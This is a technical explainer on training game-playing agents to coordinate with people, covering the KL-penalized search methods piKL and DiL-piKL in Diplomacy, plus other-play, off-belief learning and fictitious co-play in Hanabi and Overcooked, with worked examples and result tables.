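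Stopping early is also a crude control, because it ends whatever useful learning remains. The frozen version did best at 50,000 updates, the earliest point that Bakhtin and colleagues report, so the best time to stop may have been even sooner. Using the human proposals in test games as well did not help. With the same value network, the agent then scored only 25.7% against SearchBot at 50,000 updates, compared with 36.3% when it used the policy network from training. That network had therefore learned something from self-play that was useful even against human-like opponents.

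The frozen version was a strong player, but it did not play much like a person. Jacob and colleagues used 226 human no-press games to check how often each agent's most probable order for a unit matched the person's order. DORA matched 29.1% of the orders and the frozen version 37.8%. As a rough comparison, DipNet matched 47.5% on a different set of games, or 61.3% when it was shown the person's orders for the preceding units. DORA's figure is well above zero because good players often agree on an order even when their conventions differ.

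All the opponents in these tests were programs. SearchBot and DipNet learned from human games, but a high score against them does not show that an agent would do well with people. Starting from human play led to a different policy than DORA's random start did. The frozen version scored 3.2% among six DORAs, and DORA scored 2.2% among six frozen versions.

### Other-play

A different approach is to forgo human games and change the training so that private conventions don't pay. Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced with the lever game, relies on the symmetries of a game, meaning relabelings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, one can swap the colors of the cards. The program shuffles these labels separately for each player in every training game, so a code based on one particular color stops working. The agent maximizes the average of

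J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over random relabelings φ, where J is the joint score of the two players' policies.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a second lever game, in which two players receive a reward only if they choose the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on a lever worth 1, but two agents trained separately choose the same one only one time in nine, so they average 0.11. Other-play chooses the lever worth 0.9 because it is the only one both players can identify without labels.

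In Hanabi, other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Twenty members of a board game club also scored higher with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent. Hu and colleagues gave both agents the same 20 decks, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of them and tied on two. Players still lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent, compared with 85% with the self-play agent.

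Hand-written rules had already reached roughly this level. An earlier agent designed for human partners had averaged about 15 points, though with different people. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that people still considered rule-based Hanabi agents better teammates than learning agents.

Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on labels. One of the other-play agents used a hint of any color to tell its partner to play the fifth card, a code that works even when the colors are swapped. Treutlein and colleagues proved that several incompatible policies can be equally good under other-play's objective, and the method does not choose among them consistently. They showed that adding a tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but they regard this as a sign that the formal problem leaves out something important,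 because strangers should not have to rely on an arbitrary rule.

### Off-belief learning

A self-play agent can infer almost anything from a partner's action, because it knows how its copies choose. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2021) prevents this by training the agent as if all earlier actions had come from a fixed policy π₀, usually random play, and all later actions will come from π₁, the policy it is learning. A random player's hint that a card is green reveals only that the card is green, so the agent can't infer that the card is also safe to play. It can still give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on what they reveal.

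The effect appears in a small game where Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the barrier and let Bob see the pet, or end the game and take 1 point. Self-play agents use the light as a code, which earns 10 points when an agent plays with a copy of itself. But half of the training runs produce the opposite code, so agents from different runs often lose 10. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn 5 points with any partner trained the same way.

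Off-belief learning has only one solution for a given π₀ if players act in turn and the agent keeps a fixed amount of randomness in its choices. One can compute it backwards from the last turn, because each choice depends on π₀ and on later choices that have already been computed. Repeating the process with π₁ in place of π₀ gives a second level, in which agents infer a little from one another's actions, and each further level adds another step of inference.

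| Training method | With its own copies | With agents from other runs | With an imitation of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

These are average Hanabi scores out of 25. The self-play agents had a different network design, so their row allows only a rough comparison. Other-play agents worked almost as well with agents from other runs as with their own copies, yet they did poorly with the agent that imitated human play. Off-belief learning agents did much better with it, but Hu and colleagues did not test them with people.

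Off-belief learning's guarantee of a single solution also fails when players move simultaneously, as they do in Diplomacy. In a game with only one simultaneous move, it is identical to self-play. To get around this, Hu and colleagues suggest treating the players as if they choose one after another without seeing the earlier choices.

At Munich, the result would depend on which power chooses first. (The paper covers only games with a shared score, but this example uses each power's own payoff.) If Italy chooses first, Austria assumes that Italy chose at random, so moving is worth 1.5 on average and supporting is worth 1. Austria therefore moves, and Italy supports because it expects this. If Austria chooses first, Italy moves and Austria supports, by the same reasoning. An Austria trained with the first order and an Italy trained with the second would both move and bounce, so the developers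 would need a convention for which power chooses first.

### Fictitious co-play

Much of the work with human partners uses Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) showed that agents trained there without human data played very well with themselves but drastically worse with an imitation of a person. Fictitious co-play is meant to fix this by widening the range of training partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) first trained 32 agents separately by self-play. They saved each one at the start of training, halfway to its final score and at the end, so the pool varied in both conventions and skill. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all these partners, none of which could adapt to it.

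The unskilled partners were essential. When paired with an imitation of human play, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game if the training pool included unskilled partners, but only 4.7 if it contained just the fully trained agents. In an online study with 114 people, fictitious co-play scored higher than self-play and than a group of agents trained together, and people preferred it as a partner. It also beat an agent trained as the best response to an imitation policy. That last result is weaker evidence about human data in general, because Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of the data to train that agent's partner.

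Fictitious co-play can prepare an agent only for behavior that appears in its pool of training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where onion soup is the more efficient choice. Partners trained only on reward all make onion soup, so when a person wants to make tomato soup, the agent interferes.

One response is to search for conventions that differ from one another and train an agent with them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) does this in Overcooked with an agent called CoMeDi. It was the only agent in the study to score above 3.25, the average people reached with an expert human partner, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.045). People followed several conventions in these games, and ordinary self-play found one that worked well in only about half of the situations where the choice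 mattered.

### Can an agent derive what people do?

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a common test for these methods in Hanabi. Each entrant plays 1,000 games with programs that stand in for people. The researchers released 3,079 human games for training and kept the stand-ins private so that nobody could train against them. Their own entrants included off-belief learning, fictitious co-play, a best response to an imitation policy and an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that current methods still have great difficulty producing agents compatible with people.

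To build the stand-ins, Dizdarević and colleagues trained imitation policies on more than 147,000 human games, then improved them by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from human play. All the games came from a community that uses the H-group conventions, a large collection of signals that players wrote down and teach one another. An agent that knows only the rules of Hanabi cannot work out which signals this community chose.

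The strongest argument for training without human data is that many tasks have no large archive of human behavior. An agent trained this way also doesn't learn to copy human mistakes, and Strouse and colleagues showed that such an agent can be a good partner for ordinary people in a simple game. Not needing human data matters little in Diplomacy, because researchers already had more than 150,000 human games. Such records can be very useful. In Hanabi, agents that learned from human games scored higher than human experts did when paired with strangers, according to *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022).

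These methods are also harder to apply to Diplomacy. Its map has no obvious symmetries for other-play to use, since each power starts among different neighbors and coasts. Fictitious co-play would take a lot of compute. The main DORA run used 192 graphics processors, and a pool as large as that of Strouse and colleagues would take 32 such runs. Even then, the pool might not contain the human conventions.

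Some conventions have no basis in the rules, such as ordering a convoy to Switzerland to propose a draw. An agent that reasons only from the rules and the score has no reason to interpret that order as an offer, and no way to work out a human language.

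## A penalty for departing from human play, applied during search

To counter the drift away from human play, Jacob and colleagues modified the search that an agent runs before each move. Their method, piKL, subtracts from the agent's expected score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the agent's policy and an imitation policy. It needs no self-play, since all its networks can be trained on human games.

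### The objective and its solution

Suppose for now that the other players' policies are fixed, so each action a has a known expected score Q(a). The agent looks for the policy π that maximizes

U(π) = Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · D(π ‖ τ).

The first term is the expected score. In the second, λ is the weight of the penalty and τ is the imitation policy, called the anchor policy because the penalty keeps the agent's policy close to it. If λ is zero, the agent takes the action with the highest value. As λ grows, its policy approaches τ.

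The best policy has an exact formula:

π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of τ(b) · exp(Q(b)/λ) over all actions b, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the value, which gives Q(a) = λ · ln(π\*(a)/τ(a)) + λ · ln Z. Put this into the objective, and the terms containing τ cancel:

U(π) = λ · ln Z − λ · D(π ‖ π\*).

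The agent cannot change the first term. The divergence in the second term is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so only π\* maximizes the expression.

For any two actions, the formula means that

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = τ(a)/τ(b) · exp( (Q(a) − Q(b))/λ ).

The agent starts from the odds that a human would choose an action and multiplies them by e, about 2.7, for every λ of extra value the action has. Scores in Diplomacy run from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.1, an action must be worth 0.1 more for its odds to be multiplied by e, compared with only 0.001 more at λ = 0.001.

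### Three actions at different weights

Suppose an agent has three possible actions. People choose them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their values are 0.14, 0.16 and 0.20, so the action people almost never choose is the best. At λ = 0.1, the three products τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) are

0.70 · e^1.4 = 2.84, 0.29 · e^1.6 = 1.44 and 0.01 · e^2 = 0.07.

They add up to 4.35, and dividing each by this total gives the second row of the table.

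| Weight λ | First action | Second action | Third action | Expected score | KL divergence from human play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.146 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 33% | 2% | 0.148 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 31% | 59% | 0.181 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% | 0.200 | 4.6 |

At λ = 0.1 the agent plays almost like a person and gains almost nothing. The third action, which people rarely choose, becomes more likely than the first once λ falls below 0.06/ln 70, or about 0.014. At λ = 0.01 the agent usually chooses the third action, and at 0.001 it almost always does.

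By the same arithmetic, an order that people give once in a thousand times must be worth 6.9λ more than one they nearly always give to become equally likely. At λ = 0.1 that is 69% of the entire game, so this will practically never happen. At λ = 0.001 it is 0.7 percentage points, and even a one-in-a-million order needs only 1.4. A low weight therefore does little by itself to prevent unusual play. The list of candidate actions is a stricter limit, because the search cannot choose an order that the imitation policy never proposed.

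### When every player adjusts at once

In Diplomacy the values are not fixed, because they depend on what six other players are about to do. Jacob and colleagues built their method on hedge, an alternative to regret matching. After round t, each player's next policy is

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ exp( Qₜ(a)/κₜ ),

where ∝ means that the player rescales the numbers to add up to 1. Qₜ(a) is the average payoff that action a would have earned against the actions the other players drew in the rounds so far. The temperature κₜ controls how random the choice is. It starts high and shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so players experiment at first and later concentrate on what has worked.

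The penalized version, piKL-hedge, changes the formula in two places. In the form that Bakhtin and colleagues gave it in 2022, it is

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ exp( (Qₜ(a) + λ · ln τ(a)) / (κₜ + λ) ).

When λ is zero, this is ordinary hedge. As κₜ approaches zero over the rounds, the formula approaches τ(a) · exp(Qₜ(a)/λ), the solution for fixed opponents. But the opponents' policies also change during the search, because each opponent applies the same formula with their own anchor. Every player therefore responds to players who also stay near human play.

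On each turn, the Diplomacy agent takes up to 30 likely actions per player from the imitation network. It then runs 512 rounds of search and draws its orders from the average of its policies across those rounds.

The value network that supplies the payoffs also learned from human games. SearchBot had to play a few turns ahead with its imitation policy before its value network gave good estimates. Jacob and colleagues trained a new network to predict the old network's estimate after four to eight more phases of human-like play. The new agent then had to play only one turn ahead, so its search needed much less computation.

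### What the penalty guarantees

Jacob and colleagues proved that the agent stays within a certain distance of its anchor, in a game with any number of players and whatever the others do. Let M be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. Let R be the agent's total regret after T rounds, meaning how much more the best fixed policy would have earned, penalty included. The average policy π̄ then satisfies

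D(π̄ ‖ τ) ≤ (1/λ) · (M + R/T).

The agent could have played the anchor in every round and incurred no penalty. Leaving the anchor can improve its payoff by at most M per round, so it must have regret if its average penalty exceeds M. Bakhtin and colleagues later showed that the average regret R/T shrinks about as fast as log T/(λT), so the limit on the agent's average divergence from the anchor approaches M/λ.

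This limit is very loose. With payoffs from 0 to 1, it is 10 at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 at λ = 0.001. In the example with three actions, no policy can have a divergence above ln 100, or 4.6, so neither limit rules anything out. Setting M to the actual spread of the three values, 0.06, lowers the limit at λ = 0.1 to 0.6, still about a hundred times the true divergence of 0.006. The theorem guarantees that the divergence is at most a constant divided by λ, but we need experiments to measure how human the play is.

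Their other main theorem applies only to two-player zero-sum games. If both players use piKL-hedge, their average policies approach an exact equilibrium of the penalized game. In the original game, without penalties, neither player can then gain more than

λ · ln(1/τ_min)

by changing policy, where τ_min is the smallest probability that the anchor gives to any action. (If the players have different weights or anchors, the larger product counts.) With a smallest probability of 0.01, the possible gain is at most 0.46 at λ = 0.1 and 0.0046 at λ = 0.001. Bakhtin and colleagues strengthened the result by proving that the current policies converge too, not just their averages, and that the penalized game has only one equilibrium for them to reach.

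A uniform anchor gives every action the same probability, so τ drops out of the formula and π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ). When every player chooses this way in response to the others, the result is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept economists introduced to describe players who make small mistakes often and large ones rarely. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) equivalently defines it as a Nash equilibrium of a game that also rewards players for being unpredictable. In the example, a uniform anchor at λ = 0.1 would produce probabilities of 25%, 30% and 45%. The human anchor produced 65%, 33% and 2% from the same values because it adds information about which mistakes people make.

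Related algorithms have the same gap between the penalized equilibrium and the original one. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied magnetic mirror descent, which penalizes a policy for moving away from both a fixed "magnet" and its own previous version. It converges quickly to a quantal response equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that opponents can therefore always exploit the result to some degree if the magnet is fixed and uniform and the penalty weight is constant. According to the paper, there is no known proof that the method still converges when the weight is gradually lowered or the magnet is replaced.

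Much less is certain for seven players. Jacob and colleagues describe convergence to an equilibrium in general terms in their introduction, but their proof relies on one player's gain being the other's loss. With more players, low regret implies only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition that regret matching also meets, though here it applies to the penalized game. There is no proof that this game has a single equilibrium, that the one the agent finds matches a human convention, or that the agent will score well with people.

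The Munich example shows that a small penalty can leave a non-human convention in place. Suppose people playing Austria support 80% of the time and otherwise move, while people playing Italy move 80% of the time and otherwise support. With the payoffs from the earlier table and λ = 1, the penalized game has only one equilibrium, in which Austria supports 96% of the time and Italy moves 99% of the time. This is the human convention, and the players follow it more reliably than people do. At λ = 0.5 there is also an equilibrium that is nearly the reverse, with Austria moving 98% of the time and Italy supporting 92% of the time. It persists because each side would lose more by changing its orders alone than it loses to the smaller penalty on its unusual orders.

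If one unit in that table is worth one percentage point of the final score, these weights correspond to 0.01 and 0.005 in Diplomacy. At the lower weight, the equilibrium the search finds can depend on chance in the early rounds, as it did with regret matching, because the players' early choices are almost random when λ is much smaller than κₜ.

### The penalty hidden in tree search

Chess and Go programs had been using a similar penalty for years without anyone describing it that way. Their standard method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores one line of play at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

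Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that position, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves to which the policy network τ assigns high probability, and shrinks as the search tries them. The program then plays each move with probability proportional to n(a).

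Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that these proportions approximate the policy that maximizes

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ_N · D(τ ‖ π), with λ_N = c · √N / (A + N),

where A is the number of legal moves. The weight shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a longer search relies more on its own findings and less on the network. In a program such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by self-play, τ is the program's own earlier judgment. Jacob and colleagues used a network trained on human games instead, which turns the same search into a search with a human anchor.

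The divergence in this formula runs in the opposite direction from the one in piKL-hedge. It heavily penalizes a policy that neglects what people do, but only lightly penalizes one that adds something people rarely do. The solution also differs: π(a) = λ_N · τ(a)/(α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the three actions above, the two versions nearly agree at a weight of 0.1. At 0.01, tree search would give about 12%, 7% and 81%, compared with 10%, 31% and 59% for piKL-hedge. Jacob and colleagues chose their direction because it was easier to analyze and program, and did not find the exact form of the penalty critical.

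### Predicting moves in chess and Go

The chess experiments used the Maia networks, each trained on roughly 10 million online games between players in a narrow range of ratings. The one reported here, Maia1900, learned from players rated 1900 to 1999. The Go experiments used a network trained on about 73,000 professional games. Both compared the network alone with the same network guiding a search of 50 steps per move. Accuracy is how often the program's preferred move matched the person's. The win rates come from 1,000 games against the network alone, with draws counted as half a win.

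| Constant c | Chess accuracy | Chess win rate | Go accuracy | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

With c = 2, search made the programs both much stronger and slightly better at predicting people. The gains in accuracy are larger than chance would produce, since the standard errors are about 0.1 points. At this setting the penalty's weight is about 0.29 on a scale where a loss counts as −1 and a win as +1. Accuracy fell below that of the network alone only at the lowest value of c. An earlier study of the Maia networks found that search made predictions worse, but it used the settings of an ordinary chess engine, which are chosen only for strength.

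Search probably improves the predictions because people also look ahead. An imitation network chooses a move in one pass and misses some of what a player would see by calculating. The improvement was larger for stronger players and when players had more time. For Maia1900 it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes and 15 extra seconds per move, though the second figure has a standard error of about 0.6. Imitation networks are also weaker than the players they learn from. Jacob and colleagues estimate that Maia1900 falls hundreds of rating points short and that search would close much of that gap, but they did not test this against people.

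A better imitation network seems to leave less for search to add. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) reports on Allie, a chess program that searches longer in positions where it predicts that a person would think longer. Search raised Allie's accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, compared with a gain of 1.1 points for Maia1900, though on different games. Allie runs its search on human-trained networks. *Matilda* (2026) describes a program that instead starts with a human-trained network's ranking of the moves and learns to revise it using the results of an engine's search.

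### Results in Diplomacy

Jacob and colleagues could not use tree search in Diplomacy because that method assumes players move in turn. They compared piKL-hedge at several weights with ordinary hedge and regret matching, all using the same networks and candidate actions. The opponents were copies of the imitation policy that served as the anchor. With seven players, an equal share of the score is again 14.3%.

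| Search method | One agent among six imitation policies | One imitation policy among six agents |
|---|---|---|
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| Hedge, no penalty | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| Regret matching, no penalty | 46.2% | 1.4% |

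At λ = 0.1 the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation policy, for both weak and strong players. Jacob and colleagues put its score at 1.4 times that of the imitation policy, though the 21.1% in the table is closer to 1.5 times an equal share. Unlike in chess and Go, no value of λ made the agent clearly better at predicting human play than imitation alone.

At λ = 0.001, the agent scored higher than both unpenalized methods and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately. It outscored hedge by 6.2 points, about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference. This is reasonably strong evidence, though slightly weaker because λ = 0.001 was the best of five weights. But the scores fall steadily on both sides of that weight, which is less likely to happen by chance.

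The advantage almost disappeared among more varied opponents. In another test, each seat went to a random member of a pool of eight agents, including five that the same group or other researchers had published earlier. The agent with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9% and regret matching averaged 31.3% in the same games, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. In separate runs of this test, agents with a weaker penalty or none scored between 31.7% and 31.9%, and the agent with λ = 0.01 scored 29.9%. The score fell to 15.6% at λ = 0.1, the weight that best preserved human play.

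Against six copies of SearchBot, the agent with λ = 0.001 scored 16.6%, or 20.3% when it used SearchBot's more compute-intensive search settings. The agent also had better networks than SearchBot, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

### Why a mild penalty can raise the score

A penalty restricts the agent but need not lower its score, because the agent has to predict the other players' orders in the same search that chooses its own. If it already knew their orders, the penalty would lower its score. Without a penalty, the search computes an equilibrium among players who care only about their scores. With one, the agent predicts that the others will do roughly what people do, except for choices that would greatly lower their scores.

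At Munich, an Austria that always supports a human Italy earns 1.6 on average, as before. An Austria that imitates people supports 80% of the time and earns 1.40. The penalized Austria at λ = 1 supports 96% of the time and earns 1.56. An unpenalized search might settle on either arrangement. If it chose each half the time, Austria would earn 1.10 on average, less than by imitation. The penalized Austria loses a little because it still sometimes moves, but it would lose much more by expecting the wrong orders from Italy.

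A forecast of this kind can also be more accurate than the imitation policy's. Jacob and colleagues note that imitation policies sometimes make blunders that strong players would avoid. If an order would lower a player's expected score by 20 percentage points, piKL-hedge at λ = 0.1 divides the order's odds by e², or about 7. Bakhtin and colleagues consider this an advantage over an agent that plays a best response to the imitation policy, because such an agent learns to rely on mistakes that good players rarely make.

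The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from Hanabi, where Jacob and colleagues combined the penalty with a search method called SPARTA. A player using SPARTA simulates each possible action, assuming that the partner follows an imitation policy. The researchers tested it with a partner who did follow that policy and with one who was also searching, which makes the assumption false. The penalty's weights are larger than in Diplomacy because Hanabi scores go up to 25.

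| Weight λ | Partner follows the imitation policy | Partner also searches | Accuracy in predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 20.56 | 20.23 | 25.3% |
| 0.5 | 21.16 | 23.11 | 56.0% |
| 2 | 17.71 | 21.63 | 62.4% |
| Imitation policy alone | 8.81 | 8.81 | 63.6% |

A mild penalty added almost 2.9 points when both players searched, but only 0.6 when the partner followed the imitation policy. Each searching player assumed that the other followed the imitation policy. This was not exactly right when both searched, but the penalty kept them close enough to that policy for the assumption to be useful. Without the penalty, two searching players scored slightly lower than one searching player with a weaker partner who followed the imitation policy as expected.

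The Diplomacy results have other possible explanations. In the games with the largest gain, all six opponents used the network that served as the anchor, so the agent had an unusually accurate model of them. The gain was smaller in the mixed pool, perhaps because those opponents varied, as real ones do. The penalty might also have protected the agent from errors in its value network, which learned from human games and is probably least reliable after orders that people seldom give. Jacob and colleagues did not test these effects separately.

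Bakhtin and colleagues later found that the penalty added little when they used it only during search. They tested a version that draws λ at random in each round, using policy and value networks trained on human games. It scored hardly better than ordinary hedge against a mixed population of agents. The same search scored much higher with networks that had also been trained with the penalty.

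## Self-play training with the penalty

Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty only when their agents chose a move, and they did not train their networks on the agents' own games. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues put a version of the penalized search inside DORA's self-play loop. They named the search DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), the training method RL-DiL-piKL and the agents Diplodocus. Two versions of Diplodocus later ranked first and third in a tournament with people.

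Other researchers had already penalized learning agents for departing from human play, notably in AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, mostly to help the agents learn faster and explore better. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted an agent that could predict people and work with them.

### Drawing the weight at random

The earlier search gave every player one fixed λ. In DiL-piKL, each player draws a new λ in every round of the search and uses it in the piKL-hedge formula. One can think of each λ as a type of player, and the lower the λ, the more the player puts the score ahead of human habits. The distribution over λ represents each player's uncertainty about the types of the other six.

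The random draw also changes the shape of the forecasts. With a single λ, the odds of an action fall exponentially with the value it gives up. If people make a certain blunder 5% of the time and it loses them 20 percentage points of the final score, then at λ = 0.01 the formula divides the blunder's odds by e²⁰, which leaves a probability of about one in nine billion. If λ is instead equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, a player with λ = 0.1 makes the blunder about 0.7% of the time and the others almost never do, so the average is 0.18%. The search thus assigns blunders a much lower probability than the imitation policy does, but still allows for them. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that these forecasts may suit a wider range of playing styles, and they found that drawing λ worked better in practice than fixing it.

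A mix of types can also remove a non-human convention. In the Munich example, people playing Austria support 80% of the time and people playing Italy move 80% of the time. If one unit of payoff is worth one percentage point of the final score, the four weights become 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on the scale of the payoff table. If every player had a weight of 0.01, or if all had 0.1, the reversed arrangement would also be an equilibrium. When all four weights are equally likely, only the human convention remains an equilibrium. Players with the highest weight follow it roughly 80% of the time whatever the others do, which lowers everyone else's payoff from the reversed orders. In this equilibrium, Austria supports 95% of the time on average and Italy moves 96% of the time.

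### The weight that the agent plays

Diplodocus uses this mix to predict the other players, but it chooses its own orders with a low λ. In test games, it assumes that every player's λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and it uses 0.0001 to choose its own orders. At that weight, the penalty is little more than a tie-breaker. Even a one-in-a-million order needs an advantage of only 0.14 percentage points to become as likely as the usual one. The penalty therefore influences the agent's moves mainly through its forecasts of the other players and, after training, its value network.

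An Austria that plays with the lowest weight always supports Italy at Munich. It averages 1.6 against a human Italy, while the Austria with a single λ of 1 averages 1.56.

The search also draws the agent's own λ from the full distribution, even though the agent will play the lowest value. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which describes a later agent that also negotiates, explains that this models the other players' ignorance of the agent's λ. Otherwise, the search could find equilibria that depend on the other players knowing it. If Italy knew that Austria's λ was the lowest of the four, the Munich example would have a second equilibrium, in which Austria always moves and Italy supports 72% of the time. An Austria that relied on this would earn only 0.6 from a human Italy, who supports 20% of the time.

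The agent uses different penalty weights on the first turn. It assumes weights from 0.01 to about 0.32 for all players and uses 0.01 for its own moves. At this weight, an advantage of one percentage point multiplies an opening's odds by e. At 0.0001 the factor would be e¹⁰⁰, and the agent would nearly always choose the opening its value network rated highest. The higher weights make its openings more varied, as human openings are, and lead it to expect more human-like openings from the other players.

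Bakhtin and colleagues describe the available designs as varying along two dimensions, the λ the agent assumes for the population and the λ it uses when it plays.

| | Assumes others have λ near zero | Assumes others have a very high λ |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays λ near zero** | Equilibrium for the plain score | Best response to imitation |
| **Plays a very high λ** | Imitation | Imitation |

An agent with a very high λ imitates people regardless of what it expects the other players to do. Jacob and colleagues used the same λ for every player in their search, so changing it could only move an agent between equilibrium and imitation. Diplodocus plays with a λ near zero, and its assumptions about the other players fall between the two columns.

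### What the convergence theorem covers

In two-player zero-sum games, the convergence result for a single λ extends to a mix of types. If both players use DiL-piKL, the policies of all their types converge with probability 1 to the only Bayes–Nash equilibrium of the penalized game. In this equilibrium, each type plays the best response to the opponent's policy averaged over its types, taking into account the penalty at the responding type's own λ.

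After T rounds, the expected divergence between a type's current policy and its equilibrium policy is at most on the order of log T/(λT). Without constants, the bound after 256 rounds is 0.22 at λ = 0.1, but 217 at λ = 0.0001. It therefore barely constrains the lowest type in a search of that length.

Like the earlier result, the theorem does not extend to seven players, although Bakhtin and colleagues proved that each type has low regret in a game of any size. The theorem also assumes fixed payoffs, but during training the payoffs of the one-turn games change whenever the value network does. The Munich mix has a single equilibrium because of its particular numbers, and there is no proof that a Diplomacy position will have only one.

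### The training loop

Bakhtin and colleagues first trained an imitation policy and a value network on about 46,000 games from webDiplomacy. They included games with and without messages, and gave the network an input indicating which kind each game was. They trained the policy only on the better-rated half of the players, and left out turns on which a player had missed the deadline. One copy of the trained imitation policy became the initial policy network for self-play, and another stayed fixed throughout training as the anchor.

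On each turn of a training game, the policy network proposes up to 50 actions for each player, with the same limit of six per unit as in DORA. DiL-piKL then runs for 256 rounds, using the value network for the payoffs and the anchor for the human probabilities. The program trains both networks on the results with DORA's loss functions. Finally, it draws a λ at random for each player and chooses an action from the policy for that λ.

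The policy network also learns to predict the policy for a randomly drawn λ. It therefore keeps proposing ordinary human orders alongside higher-scoring ones, and both networks train on the positions that each kind of play produces.

| | DORA | Diplodocus |
|---|---|---|
| **Networks at the start** | Random | Trained on human games |
| **Anchor policy** | None | Imitation policy, fixed throughout |
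| **Search on each turn** | Regret matching | DiL-piKL |
| **Double oracle** | Yes | No |
| **Actions in training games** | From the equilibrium | From the policy of a random λ |

The anchor counters the drift seen in HumanDNVI, an earlier agent that used human play only as a starting point. Every search includes the term λ · ln τ(a), so the human probabilities affect every training target. These probabilities also favor common human orders over rare ones, which the frozen proposals did not.

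Bakhtin and colleagues left out double oracle because the anchor already provided enough variety. The omission probably makes very unusual orders harder to discover. DORA could search for good orders that its policy network had not proposed, but Diplodocus can learn an order only after its policy network happens to propose it.

The value network learns what a position is worth if this mix of players continues the game. The mix of players matters most where a single mistake does serious damage, as in a stalemate line, a chain of units that no attack can break as long as the defenders give the right orders. Suppose they must do so ten turns in a row. If they blunder on 5% of turns, like the imitation policy in the earlier example, the line survives with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. At the mix's rate of 0.18%, it survives 98% of the time. A value network trained on the imitation policy's games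 would greatly underrate the defense.

The agent has two versions, Diplodocus-Low, trained with penalty weights (λ) of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High, trained with 0.01 and 0.1. The names refer to the smaller weight in each pair. In test games, both versions use the same search, the same anchor and the same low λ for their own orders, so they differ only in what their networks learned.

A penalty of this kind can also go directly into the training loss. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* and the Diplodocus work both apply it through search, whereas *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trains driving agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and adds

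λ · D(τ ‖ π),

averaged over the situations that the agents meet in their own driving. The anchor is again a fixed imitation policy, and λ = 0 gives ordinary self-play. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in Diplodocus, as it does in tree search.

### BRBot and the trouble with a best response

A simpler plan would be to learn the best response to the imitation policy. Bakhtin and colleagues built such an agent, BRBot, with the same training loop. In each training game, one player has λ = 0 and the other six have a practically infinite λ, so BRBot learns to score as highly as possible against six imitation policies. (The paper's list of training settings has these two values reversed, but an agent with an infinite λ would only imitate.)

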